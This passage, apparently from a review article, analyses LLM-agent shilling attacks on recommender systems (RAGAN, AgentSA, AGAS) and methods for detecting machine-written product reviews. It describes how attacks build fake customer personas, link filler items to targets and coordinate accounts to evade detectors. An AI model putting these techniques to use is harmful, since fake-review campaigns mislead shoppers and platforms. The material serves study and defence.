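No human readers judged the reviews. The paper includes three of RAGAN's reviews, and even these resemble each other. The two five-star reviews, of a guitar tuner and a guitar stand, both call the product "a fantastic value" and then "highly recommend it to anyone". The reviewer of the stand mentions their age, and the reviewer of a sushi restaurant is grateful for the menu's large print, so two of the three seem to be written as the same elderly customer. RAGAN also draws a new style for each review, so one account could sound like a pensioner when reviewing a guitar stand and like a teenager when reviewing an amplifier. A moderator who read the account's full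 history might notice the change, which would not be visible in a single review.

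## Testing with simulated customers, and why measured effects differ so much

In Agent4SR, a language model plays the same invented customer in every review an account posts, which avoids RAGAN's changes of voice within one account. Gu and colleagues released Agent4SR in 2025 and renamed it AgentSA in the version they published in February 2026, *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. The main results are the same in both versions.

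AgentSA put a target book in the top ten for 19 per cent of users when the recommender used only ratings, but for about 1 per cent when it also used reviews. RAGAN reached more than half of users on a recommender that uses text, so the two studies give very different impressions of how vulnerable such systems are.

### How the simulated customers work

The attack uses GPT-4o-mini to describe the target item's features and invent a customer who would like it, specifying how often that person rates and reviews products. A second query checks whether this person would want the product, and the program replaces any persona that would not. The model then picks a varied set of fake customers from a larger pool of personas.

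Each fake customer gives the target five stars and a favourable review. The program then shows the customer batches of other products, and the customer rates and reviews those that suit its persona. Before each rating, the program retrieves three of the customer's earlier entries about products with similar titles, along with its three most recent entries. A customer who disliked one noisy pet fountain is therefore less likely to praise another. The number of these extra products, called filler items, depends on the persona's habits, whereas older attacks usually give every account the same number.

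AgentSA also has the model list the features a filler item shares with the target and rewrite the item's review to mention them. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the target is a large high-definition screen and the filler item is a game controller. The first draft praises the controller's feel and portability. The rewritten review adds that the controller is a peripheral device that makes games immersive, a description that would also fit the screen. This is meant to make the recommender link the two products and show the screen to people who like the controller. Readers would have little reason to be suspicious, because the review never mentions the screen.

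The fake customers can only choose among the products the platform shows them. Gu and colleagues simulated this step by showing popular products more often. This probably filled the fake profiles with popular items, as the much older bandwagon attack does.

### Results with and without review text

The tests used one year of Amazon ratings and reviews from each of three categories: books (3,441 users and 3,569 items), automotive products (2,700 and 3,090) and pet supplies (880 and 522). The standard attack size of 5 per cent meant 172, 135 and 44 fake accounts. Gu and colleagues picked ten target items at random in each category and averaged the results. The average book had about 12 genuine ratings, so more than nine in ten of a typical target book's ratings would have been fake.

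The attacks targeted four recommenders. NMF and NeuNMF are forms of matrix factorization and use only ratings. The other two are two-tower models, in which one network turns the user into a list of numbers, another does the same for the item, and the model compares the two lists. Both combine review text with the identities of the user and item, one at an early stage ("early fusion") and the other at a late stage ("late fusion"). The table shows AgentSA's HR@10 and that of the best older attack for each recommender.

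| Recommender | Books, older | Books, AgentSA | Automotive, older | Automotive, AgentSA | Pets, older | Pets, AgentSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.1886 | 0.1891 | 0.0320 | 0.0618 | 0.1160 | 0.0934 |
| NeuNMF | 0.0438 | 0.0548 | 0.0142 | 0.0225 | 0.1575 | 0.1885 |
| Two-tower, early fusion | 0.0074 | 0.0112 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 | 0.0232 | 0.0269 |
| Two-tower, late fusion | 0.0057 | 0.0063 | 0.0033 | 0.0031 | 0.0205 | 0.0210 |

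On NMF, the best older method was the segmented attack, in which each fake account gives the highest rating to the target and the most popular items and the lowest rating to everything else. It uses no language model, yet it matched AgentSA on books and beat it on pet supplies. AgentSA did best on books, but the book data may be easier to attack, since the segmented attack also did about six times as well on books as on automotive products. Gu and colleagues suggest instead that AgentSA did best there because language models know a lot about books.

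The hit ratios for the two-tower models are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often users saw the target items before the attack. But the average item's hit ratio must be about ten divided by the number of items in the catalogue, however good or bad the recommender is. That is 0.0028 for books, 0.0032 for automotive products and 0.0192 for pet supplies. AgentSA's hit ratio is therefore no better than an average item's without any attack for automotive products, and only slightly better for pet supplies. For books, it is four times the average with early fusion and about twice with late fusion.

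The attack may still have had some effect in every category. A few popular items usually fill most of users' recommendation lists, so ten randomly chosen targets could easily have started with hit ratios near zero. Either way, the number of users is small, since a hit ratio of 0.0112 on the book data is about 39 users out of 3,441.

### Which parts of the attack mattered

Gu and colleagues removed parts of AgentSA and repeated the attack on the book data. The table gives HR@10.

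| Version | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentSA | 0.0112 | 0.0063 |
| Reviews without the target's features | 0.0078 | 0.0056 |
| Random numbers in place of review text | 0.0072 | 0.0058 |
| Random personas | 0.0078 | 0.0044 |
| No step to make the personas varied | 0.0108 | 0.0066 |

This test comes close to separating the effect of the review text from that of the star ratings. With early fusion, replacing the reviews with random numbers lowered the hit ratio from 0.0112 to 0.0072, or from about 39 users to 25. Ordinary machine-written reviews, without the target's features, reached about 27 users, so most of the benefit of the text came from those features. With late fusion, the full attack reached only about two more users than the version with random numbers.

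These differences are small enough that chance could have affected them, and the study doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The versions may also differ in their ratings. The fake customers consult their earlier reviews before rating the next product, so different text can lead to different ratings.

With early fusion, giving the fake customers random personas did as much damage as removing the borrowed features, and with late fusion it did more damage than any other change. The persona determines both which filler items an account rates and what it writes. In the RAGAN experiments too, the choice of filler items seemed to matter more than the quality of the prose.

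### Whom the attack reached, and whether detectors noticed

The least active fifth of users tended to see the target more often than users as a whole. This is probably because a recommender with little data on someone's taste relies more on how well an item does with everyone else, which is what the fake ratings change. Even these users had at least five ratings each. Real platforms have many customers with only one or two, who may be even easier to influence.

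Gu and colleagues also repeated the attack on targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. The hit ratios were higher than for random targets, as in Lam and Riedl's film experiment, but they stayed below about 0.04 on the two-tower models.

Gu and colleagues tested AgentSA's stealth with two detectors of fake accounts. FAP spreads suspicion from account to account through the items they have rated, and BayesDetector learns from labelled examples. Both were less successful against AgentSA than against any of the older attacks. Both detectors look at ratings, and Gu and colleagues left the detection of machine-written text outside their study, arguing that it depends mostly on the language model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a text detector would have caught the reviews.

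### Accounts that work as a group

AgentSA's fake customers act independently, but *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates them, the Agentic Group Attack System (AGAS). In every round, a language model assigns each account one of four roles: probing how the recommender reacts, rating ordinary products as cover, promoting the target or doing nothing. After each round, the coordinator checks the recommendations its accounts receive. If the target stops rising or the platform seems to be discarding ratings, it slows the campaign down or pauses the most conspicuous accounts.

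The accounts in AGAS rate items but write no reviews, and none of the recommenders tested uses text. The results are therefore evidence about coordinated accounts, not about machine-written reviews.

In the main tests, the attacks tried to promote unpopular items. On a matrix-factorization recommender for MovieLens films, HR@10 was 0.0018 without an attack, 0.0127 with AgentSA and 0.0400 with AGAS. On Amazon data, the corresponding figures were 0.0004, 0.0056 and 0.0161. AGAS's roughly threefold lead over AgentSA may depend on the settings. In a separate comparison of language models, where GPT-5.1 ran both attacks, AGAS scored only 18 per cent higher than AgentSA (0.0406 against 0.0345).

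AGAS also depends on feedback between rounds. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 18 rounds, and the whole attack took about 24 minutes in their simulation. On a platform that retrains its recommender once a day, the coordinator would wait a day to see the effect of each round. The campaign would then last more than two weeks, giving platform staff more time to notice it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested AgentSA against five detectors and got a much less favourable result than its inventors had. The detectors found between 75 and 91 per cent of its accounts, and 86 to 95 per cent of the accounts they flagged were fake. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since an attack can be harder to catch than older ones and still be easy to catch. Nguyen and colleagues think the accounts overlap because the same procedure produces them all.

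The test conditions seem to have favoured the detectors. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if roughly a third to a half of the accounts were fake. If 3 per cent were fake, as in a typical attack test, about two in three of the accounts flagged by the detector BaseDetect would be genuine. For AGAS, the same calculation implies, strangely, that BaseDetect flagged over half of the genuine users but only a third of the fake ones, so the claim that AGAS evades detection needs a separate test. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) has since introduced a detector against AgentSA that combines text with the timing of reviews and the links between accounts.

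### The same simple attack gives very different results

All three research groups ran the random attack, so it can be used to compare their studies. It involves no language model, optimisation or review text. The table shows its HR@10 on matrix-factorization recommenders, none of which uses review text.

| Study | Data | Recommender | HR@10 of the random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Musical Instruments | WRMF | 0.265 |
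| Yang and colleagues | Automotive | WRMF | 0.114 |
| Gu and colleagues | Books | NMF | 0.100 |
| Gu and colleagues | Automotive | NMF | 0.012 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MovieLens | MF | 0.004 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Amazon | MF | 0.001 |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest, so a hit ratio of 0.3 in one study may come from a weaker attack than a hit ratio of 0.03 in another. Dividing each hit ratio by the random attack's result roughly corrects for this. On automotive products, AgentSA reached five times as many people as the random attack when both targeted NMF, and RAGAN reached 2.8 times as many when both targeted WRMF. By this measure, AgentSA's simulated customers improved more on the random attack than RAGAN did, although RAGAN's hit ratio was five times AgentSA's.

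### Explaining the gap on recommenders that read text

The best place to compare RAGAN and AgentSA is the automotive data, where the two studies used samples of similar size.

| | RAGAN | AgentSA |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 2,928 | 2,700 |
| Items | 1,835 | 3,090 |
| Genuine ratings | 20,473 | 29,346 |
| Fake accounts | 88 | 135 |
| Choice of targets | Not stated | Ten at random |
| What the recommender learns from | Whether a user rated an item | The number of stars |
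| HR@10, matrix factorization | 0.319 | 0.062 |
| HR@10, text-reading recommender | 0.462 (DeepCoNN) | 0.003 (two-tower) |

RAGAN's hit ratio is about five times AgentSA's on matrix factorization, and more than 140 times AgentSA's on the recommender that uses review text. The gap widens because RAGAN does better on that recommender than on matrix factorization, while AgentSA loses about 95 per cent of its effect.

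**Attack size** can't explain this, because AgentSA had more fake accounts. RAGAN still scored 0.178 on DeepCoNN with only 15.

**Data size** explains little of the difference in measured effects. AgentSA's target competed with 1.7 times as many items, which would lower the hit ratio of a randomly placed item by the same factor. RAGAN's hit ratio on DeepCoNN fell only from 0.562 to 0.462 when the data changed from 900 musical instruments to 1,835 automotive products.

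**Item popularity** probably doesn't explain the difference in measured effects. Unpopular targets are easier to promote, but RAGAN's hit ratios on Musical Instruments suggest that its target there was unusually popular. AgentSA's results on the two-tower models also stayed low when the targets were unpopular. The choice of targets could still matter, because a single target may happen to be easy to promote, while an average over ten depends less on any one target.

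**Access to data** seems to matter less than one might expect. RAGAN was nearly as effective with only half the data, though Yang and colleagues did not test it with almost no data, which is all AgentSA has. But their random attack needs very little information about the platform, and on automotive products it reached more people than AgentSA did on NMF.

**Optimisation against a surrogate** has a clearer effect. On Yelp, RAGAN without the surrogate lost about two-thirds of its hits on the two DeepCoNN versions, compared with 39 to 50 per cent on the three recommenders that don't use text. RAGAN may have gained from being optimised against a model related to the one it attacked. But the surrogate accounts for a factor of about three at most, and even without it RAGAN did far better on DeepCoNN than AgentSA did on a two-tower model.

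Multiplied together, the largest plausible effects of catalogue size, data access and the surrogate account for about a sixfold difference. The remaining difference, roughly 25-fold, must come mainly from the recommenders themselves or from how the experimenters trained them.

One possible reason is that the recommenders treat ratings differently. RAGAN's ignore the number of stars and learn which products each customer is likely to rate, so 88 fake ratings can make an obscure product look like a best-seller. AgentSA's predict how many stars a customer would give. Fake five-star ratings can raise that prediction to five at most, and many rival products may already be close to five. This could help explain why even the random attack did nine times as well in RAGAN's automotive test. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues also ignored the number of stars and got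 very low hit ratios.

The other possible explanation is the design of the text-reading recommender. DeepCoNN relies on text alone, whereas the two-tower models also use identity numbers. Identity numbers don't protect a recommender from data poisoning by themselves, because retraining also changes what the model learns about them. DeepCoNN++ uses them, and RAGAN still scored 0.631 on it with the automotive data, although the surrogate had the same design as DeepCoNN++.

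AgentSA may also have scored low because the two-tower models hadn't learned much about individual items. In the book test, the random attack added 172 five-star ratings to products that averaged about 12 ratings. NMF's predictions for the targets rose by 0.65 stars, but the early-fusion model's rose by only 0.002. A recommender that had learned from item ratings should have responded more strongly, unless its predictions were already near five. Gu and colleagues report how much each attack changed the models' errors but not how large the errors were before the attack, so we can't tell whether the models were robust or just poor recommenders.

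DeepCoNN may have the opposite problem if it overfitted its small data set. The published results therefore suggest that recommender design and training together explain most of the gap, but not how much each contributes. They don't show that a two-tower recommender is safe, or that an attack on a working platform would reach half its users.

### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment is a test of the same attacks on the same recommenders. A tester would take one data set, choose ten popular and ten unpopular target items, and build fake profiles with RAGAN, AgentSA and the random attack, using the same number of accounts and ratings for each. The profiles from the random attack would include ordinary machine-written reviews. The tester would then add each set of profiles to the training data for DeepCoNN and a two-tower model, and train both models once on star ratings and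 once on only whether a user rated an item.

If the recommender's design explains the gap, all three attacks should do well on DeepCoNN and badly on the two-tower model. If RAGAN is the stronger attack, it should beat AgentSA by a similar ratio on both. If the treatment of ratings explains it, hit ratios should change sharply when the same model switches from stars to bare ratings. The tester would also have to report each target's hit ratio before the attack and each recommender's accuracy on genuine data, to rule out a model that recommends badly to everyone.

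The full design has 12 combinations. With 20 targets and ten random starting points for each, it would require 2,400 training runs. Running the random attack on DeepCoNN, which Yang and colleagues never did, would be a much smaller test and could settle part of the question first. If crude profiles with ordinary reviews also reached a third or more of users on DeepCoNN, RAGAN's high score would be due more to DeepCoNN's weakness than to well-written reviews or careful optimisation.

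## Testing whether software can tell from the text

Most detectors in the attack studies checked for suspicious ratings, not machine-written text. Yang and colleagues counted the low perplexity of RAGAN's reviews as a sign of stealth, but several text detectors use low perplexity as evidence of machine writing.

### Low perplexity as fluency and as a warning sign

Attack studies use perplexity to check fluency, because garbled text such as ARG's strings of praise words scores high.

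Detectors use the same number in the opposite way. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of how well detectors withstand altered text, describes machine text as built from such words.

Chiang and colleagues found that when ARG attacked the recommender NRCMA using video-game reviews, its reviews had an average perplexity of 4.1, compared with 6.6 for human reviews. The lower score counts as success on a test of fluency, but a detector that flags predictable text would be more likely to flag the average ARG review than the average human one. The gap was reversed when ARG attacked DeepCoNN using office-product reviews, where its reviews scored 6.8 and human ones 5.7.

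To avoid detection, an attacker needs fake reviews whose predictability scores vary as much as those of human reviews. Human scores vary because some people write stock phrases and others write complaints full of slang and part numbers. If human reviews score from 3 to 15 and forty fakes all score between 3.9 and 4.3, the fakes are unusual only as a group. Matching the human average would not be enough, because a detector can also measure the spread of scores across reviews, or how much predictability varies within each one.

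This requirement has an exact form. Let *P* be the distribution of machine-written reviews and *Q* the distribution of human ones. For any detector that examines one review's text and nothing else,

$$\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.3, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of human reviews can catch at most 35 per cent of machine-written ones. The distance takes in every feature of the text, so two sets of reviews can have the same perplexity and still be easy to tell apart.

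Perplexity alone has been a weak signal of whether a language model wrote a review. In *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2025) tested a detector that used only perplexity and its variation within the text, and it was right 61 per cent of the time. In *Combat AI With AI*, Gambetti and Han (2023) ran a different kind of detector on live Yelp reviews. The flagged reviews had a slightly higher average perplexity than the others, 83 against 79. Their average was lower than that of the others only when Gambetti and Han made the detector stricter.

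### Detectors based on word probabilities

More refined detectors compare a text's predictability with what a language model would have produced in its place. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used example, works in three steps. A language model reads the review and records the log-probability of each word. At each position, the detector calculates the average μ and variance σ² of the log-probabilities that words drawn from the model's own predictions would have. It then combines the differences:

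$$d = \frac{\sum_j \left(\log p(s_j) - \mu_j\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

A text gets a low *d* if its writer keeps choosing words that the model rates as unlikely, and a text with a high *d* looks machine-written. Another detector, Binoculars, uses two language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under the first model by a measure of how improbable the second model's predictions are under the first. This corrects for subjects that require any writer to use unusual words.

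These detectors need a sample of human reviews for setting the threshold and a language model whose word probabilities are available, but no examples of machine-written text.

Short reviews are harder to judge because there are fewer words to average. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on 200-token passages can give a very different false-alarm rate on 20-token ones. If the score is a plain average over independent tokens, with a bell-shaped distribution for human text, it varies about 3.2 times as much over 20 tokens as over 200. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of the long human texts would then flag about 23 per cent of the short ones. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge reliably.

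Fast-DetectGPT's false-alarm rate, by contrast, stayed at 1 per cent in *Attacking Only Half the Data* when the texts were only 50 words long, but its catch rate fell from 72 to 32 per cent. This is probably because its formula already divides by the expected spread, so a short text weakens the signal without adding false alarms. Binoculars remained stable at all lengths.

Rewording hurts this type of detector more than trained classifiers, because it tends to replace predictable words with less predictable ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which studied reviews of academic papers, found that open-source detectors of this type failed on text from newer models with varied prompts, although in principle they need no retraining. A threshold that works on one set of reviews also does not always work on another. Agrahari and colleagues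 report an accuracy of 89 per cent for Binoculars on their own data, but only 50 to 51 per cent on older sets of product, restaurant and hotel reviews, which is no better than chance.

### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier, developers collect reviews labelled as human or machine-written and fine-tune a pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa, to estimate the probability that a review is machine-written. The platform chooses the probability above which it flags a review. Training requires many labelled examples, preferably from the same generators and product categories as the reviews the classifier will check.

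ProtoFewRoBERTa, the detector that Agrahari and colleagues introduced, reduces the number of examples. It treats each language model as an author with its own style. RoBERTa turns each text into a list of numbers *z*, and the detector averages the lists of a few texts by the same author *c* into a prototype *a*. The probability that *c* wrote a new review *x* is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z(x) - a_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert z(x) - a_k\rVert^2}}$$

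If a review's squared distance is 1 from the human prototype and 3 from the Llama prototype, and these are the only possible authors, the probability that a human wrote it is 88 per cent. The detector worked best with eight examples per author. An operator can add a new language model just by averaging a few of its reviews, but someone must first know that the model is in use and obtain labelled samples.

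A trained classifier can look better than it is on short texts if a report gives only the share of machine texts it caught. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, RADAR, a classifier trained against a program that rewrites text to fool it, caught 24 per cent of machine texts at full length and 74 per cent at 50 words. But at the same threshold it flagged 61 per cent of the 50-word human texts.

Simple rewording barely affected the trained classifiers in that study, but changing sentence structure as well as vocabulary lowered ProtoFewRoBERTa's accuracy from 98.3 to 89.5 per cent.

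Detection accuracy also depends on the language of the text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested publicly available English-trained classifiers on Kazakh, and one of them wrongly flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages. After the researchers set thresholds using human Kazakh text, probability-based detectors wrongly flagged only 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, but they missed much of the machine text.

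### Language models as judges

A platform can also ask a language model whether a person or a machine wrote a review. This requires no labelled examples or access to word probabilities, but it takes one query per review.

Early attempts went badly. In 2023, ChatGPT classified nearly all of ARG's reviews as human-written. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* tested seven leading models of early 2025 on 50 product reviews, which were shown with the product information. One of the seven, ChatGPT-o1, had written the fake reviews. A 2026 paper by Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, summarises the results as close to random guessing, with most reviews classified as real.

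Newer models are much better at detecting machine-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the best closed models now match trained detectors and clearly outperform models with downloadable weights. They wrongly flagged almost none of 9,687 English documents reliably known to be written by humans. Apparent false alarms were more common on newer text, but some may have been correct, because nobody could verify who had written it.

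The 2025 result therefore no longer reflects what language models can do. A two-sentence product review still contains little evidence for any judge to use, so a platform should measure the false-alarm rate on its own short reviews. The judge does not depend on a training set from one product category, but it may not recognise the writing patterns of a newly released generator.

If a person supplies the ideas for a review and a model writes the prose, whether the review should count as AI-written depends on what the platform wants to know. The benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text* and the commercial detector Pangram define AI-edited text differently, so their scores for such text are not comparable.

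### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its own text as it writes. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine a list of favoured words at each step, and the model chooses from that list more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured words. If each list contains half the vocabulary, about half the words in a human text should be favoured by chance. For *g* favoured words out of *T*, the detector computes

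$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

If 65 per cent of the words in a 200-word review are favoured, *z* is 4.2, and about one human-written text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. In a 40-word review with the same percentage, *z* is only 1.9, and about one human-written text in 35 would score that high.

A watermark detector's false-alarm rate comes from a calculation, so it should change little with a new product category. Stock phrases weaken the watermark because they leave the model few words to choose from, and rewording a review removes part of the pattern.

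The greatest limitation of watermarking is that it requires the cooperation of the generator's developer. A watermark detector cannot recognise text from a model that adds no watermark, and people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. A platform can therefore use watermarks to identify some machine-written reviews, but it cannot conclude that a review without one was written by a person.

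### How well detectors have done on reviews

Gambetti and Han started with 12,000 reviews of New York restaurants by Yelp's "elite" users, whom the site vets. They used two versions of GPT-3 to generate a total of 12,000 counterparts, one for each review. They trained several detectors on 80 per cent of the 24,000 reviews and tested them on the rest. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their reported precision and recall, assuming the test included equal numbers of human and machine-written reviews.

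| Detector | Accuracy | Machine-written reviews caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's older public detector | 76.8% | 65.0% | 11.6% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 85.1% | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-Neo, trained on these reviews | 95.5% | 95.2% | 4.2% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the reviews came from GPT-3. In the follow-up, Gambetti and Han ran the GPT-Neo detector on 131,266 reviews by ordinary users, posted since 2021, that had already passed Yelp's filter. It flagged 8.48 per cent at the threshold that had worked best in testing, but only 0.10 per cent when they required a probability of 0.99. This dependence on the threshold is a problem that newer detectors share.

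Gambetti and Han conclude that up to 8.48 per cent of these reviews were AI-generated fakes. But with a false-alarm rate of 4.2 per cent, the detector would have flagged about half as many even if nobody had used a language model. The flagged reviews were also unusually short. Their reported reading times, which were calculated from character counts, imply an average of about 195 characters, compared with 355 for the others. The human reviews used to train the detector averaged about 140 words, so it may have mistaken short reviews for machine-written ones.

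Later studies used newer generators and reported higher scores. Gambetti and Han's next data set, *AiGen-FoodReview* (2024), has more than 20,000 pairs of restaurant reviews and photographs. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the fake reviews and DALL-E 2 generated the fake photographs. The best detector reached 99.8 per cent accuracy, but it used the images as well as the text. *MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024) contains 10,000 real and 10,000 GPT-written hotel reviews in ten languages. The study found that how well a detector performed depended on the language, the hotel's location and whether the review was positive or negative.

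Agrahari and colleagues built a broader benchmark, DetectAIRev, with about 56,000 human and 179,000 machine-written reviews of clothing, hotels, films, restaurants and other subjects. The machine-written reviews came from seven models, including GPT-3, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. ProtoFewRoBERTa identified 98.3 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 79.3 per cent for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

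Schäfer and colleagues report the highest score. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-R1, wrote 78,724 reviews based on summaries of real Google reviews from before 2018. Some went through extra rounds of rewriting to sound more human, but a RoBERTa classifier still achieved an F1 score of 99.98 per cent. F1 combines the share of machine-written texts a detector finds with the share of the texts it flags that are machine-written, and is 100 per cent only if the detector makes no mistakes.

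Studies disagree about which features distinguish machine-written reviews from human ones. Agrahari and colleagues concluded that people use a richer vocabulary than language models, while Schäfer and colleagues found more varied vocabulary in the machine-written reviews. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) reviewed this literature and found no conclusive evidence that textual markers can systematically identify AI-generated reviews, and they add that any differences may disappear as the models improve. A classifier can therefore separate human from machine-written reviews almost perfectly in one data set without having learned anything that holds for machine-written reviews in general.

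### Do high scores survive a change of generator?

The best way to check a trained detector is to test it on text from models, prompts and product categories it has not seen. *Sem-Detect* (2026) did this for academic peer reviews, and the table shows its results beside those for customer reviews.

| Detector | What changed | Measure | Familiar text | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues' RoBERTa | Three new models, same prompt templates | F1 | 99.98% | 99.4–100% |
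| Schäfer and colleagues' RoBERTa | Film reviews from another benchmark | F1 | 99.98% | 41% |
| ProtoFewRoBERTa | Hotel reviews from another data set | Accuracy | 98.3% | 88% |
| ProtoFewRoBERTa | Product reviews from another data set | Accuracy | 98.3% | 70% |
| Sem-Detect | New models | Catch rate | 91% | 67% |
| Sem-Detect | New models and prompts | Catch rate | 91% | 65% |

Schäfer and colleagues' detector worked almost as well on reviews written by three new models, Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4. It did nearly as well on reviews of 20 to 100 words as on longer ones, and it also worked on reviews of health apps, a subject missing from its training data. But the new reviews used the same prompt templates as the old ones, which Schäfer and colleagues suggest may have helped.

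The share of AI-generated texts that Sem-Detect caught fell by about a quarter with new models, even when the prompts stayed the same. Its task is harder because it sorts texts into three classes instead of two. When it labelled a text as AI-generated, it was correct 97 per cent of the time with the new models, up from 93 per cent.

The detector probably did better on film reviews than its score of 41 per cent suggests. Schäfer and colleagues also list a score for each generator, and many of these are just under 0.5, which they interpret as failure on about half the texts. That can't be right, because human reviews score 0.5 in their own test set, where the detector was almost perfect overall. The figures appear to be averages over two classes when only one was present, so a single mistake by the detector cuts the score in half.

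With this corrected, the detector caught all the film reviews by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and about 99 per cent of those by the chat versions of Llama and Mistral. It caught only about 5 per cent of those by GPT-2 and 6 per cent by a version of Mistral not tuned for chat, but few people would now use such models to write reviews. The corrected results also show that the detector flagged about 12 per cent of the human film reviews, which is a more serious problem for a platform.

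It is similarly hard to say why ProtoFewRoBERTa did worse on product reviews. GPT-2 and another early model wrote the machine reviews in that data set, so the generator changed along with the products. When trained on that data set, ProtoFewRoBERTa reached 98.2 per cent, which shows that the reviews were not inherently hard to classify.

These studies suggest that a detector trained on several current chat models has a reasonable chance of recognising text from the next one if people use it in similar ways. The evidence that it would also work on new prompts and new kinds of review is weaker. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), another study of academic peer review, argues that most detection studies overstate performance because they test only text generated without trying to avoid detection.

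A platform testing a detector should keep at least one generator, one set of prompts and one product category out of the training data. It should set the detection threshold before looking at the results and report false alarms separately for short, medium and long reviews. *How Short Is Too Short?* cites a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents in which false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so a vendor's figure for other kinds of text is a poor guide.

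### What a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means

Most test sets contain about as many machine-written reviews as human ones, or more. On a real platform, genuine reviews may greatly outnumber fakes, in which case even a detector with a low false-alarm rate would flag many genuine reviews as fake.

Suppose a platform has a million reviews, and 3 per cent of them are machine-written fakes. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other reviews. It therefore flags 27,000 fakes and 48,500 other reviews, so only about 36 per cent of the flagged reviews are fakes.

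In general, if π is the share of fakes, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged reviews that are fake is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The next table keeps the 3 per cent share of fakes and changes the detector.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Other reviews flagged | Share of flags that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
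| 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27,000 | 970 | 97% |
| 65% | 1% | 19,500 | 9,700 | 67% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises the share of correct flags far more than any possible increase in the catch rate. Even if a detector caught every fake, only 38 per cent of its flags would be correct with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes needs a false-alarm rate below about 2.8 per cent for most of its flags to be correct. Gambetti and Han's best detector has a rate of 4.2 per cent, so about 41 per cent of its flags would be correct.

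Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 genuine reviews, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 genuine reviews with no false alarms. The tester has to know that people wrote them, so many studies use reviews from before ChatGPT, though these may not represent how customers write now.

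### Honest customers also use writing tools

All these calculations count machine-written reviews as fake, but some honest customers also use a chatbot to write theirs. Suppose 10 per cent of the 970,000 genuine reviews in the example are machine-written. A perfect text detector would flag all 30,000 fakes and 97,000 honest reviews, so fewer than one in four flagged reviews would be fake. The detector would also miss every hand-written fake. Better detection of machine text cannot solve either problem, because an honest review differs from a fake one in whether the customer used the product, and the wording may not show that.

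Customers who only ask a program to correct their writing also risk having their reviews flagged as AI-generated. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* compared peer reviews written by people, generated by a model, and written by people but polished by a model. Pangram flagged more than 90 per cent of the generated reviews and none of the purely human ones. But both Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, labelled a noticeable share of the polished reviews as AI-generated.

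Good spelling is an especially unfair clue, because careful writers and people who use grammar checkers also spell well. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Using AI to catch AI* (2025) calls flawless spelling and grammar a major red flag. It describes a detection system that identified over 97 per cent of computer-generated reviews by combining text with timing and account data. Honest customers who spell badly can be misclassified too. ProtoFewRoBERTa classified the human review "Gud prodct. Wurks gr8! Thnx." as machine-written, and made the same mistake with the correctly spelled "Great value. Worked as expected. Would buy again."

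*How Short Is Too Short?* notes that detectors are also known to flag the writing of non-native speakers. These customers have good reason to use a writing tool, which could also get their reviews flagged. A platform that deleted reviews based on a text score would remove many of their honest opinions and distort the ratings it was trying to protect. It is safer to use the score to choose which reviews to check first, then decide whether to delete them using other evidence, such as whether the account bought the product.

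## Testing whether readers can tell

Platforms also rely on customers to report fake reviews and on staff to check for them. In most tests with text from recent language models, people have told machine-written reviews from human ones with 50 to 57 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. Accuracy alone can hide differences in how people judge, because a reader who believes every review is human-written can score the same as one who guesses at random.

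### Running a fair test

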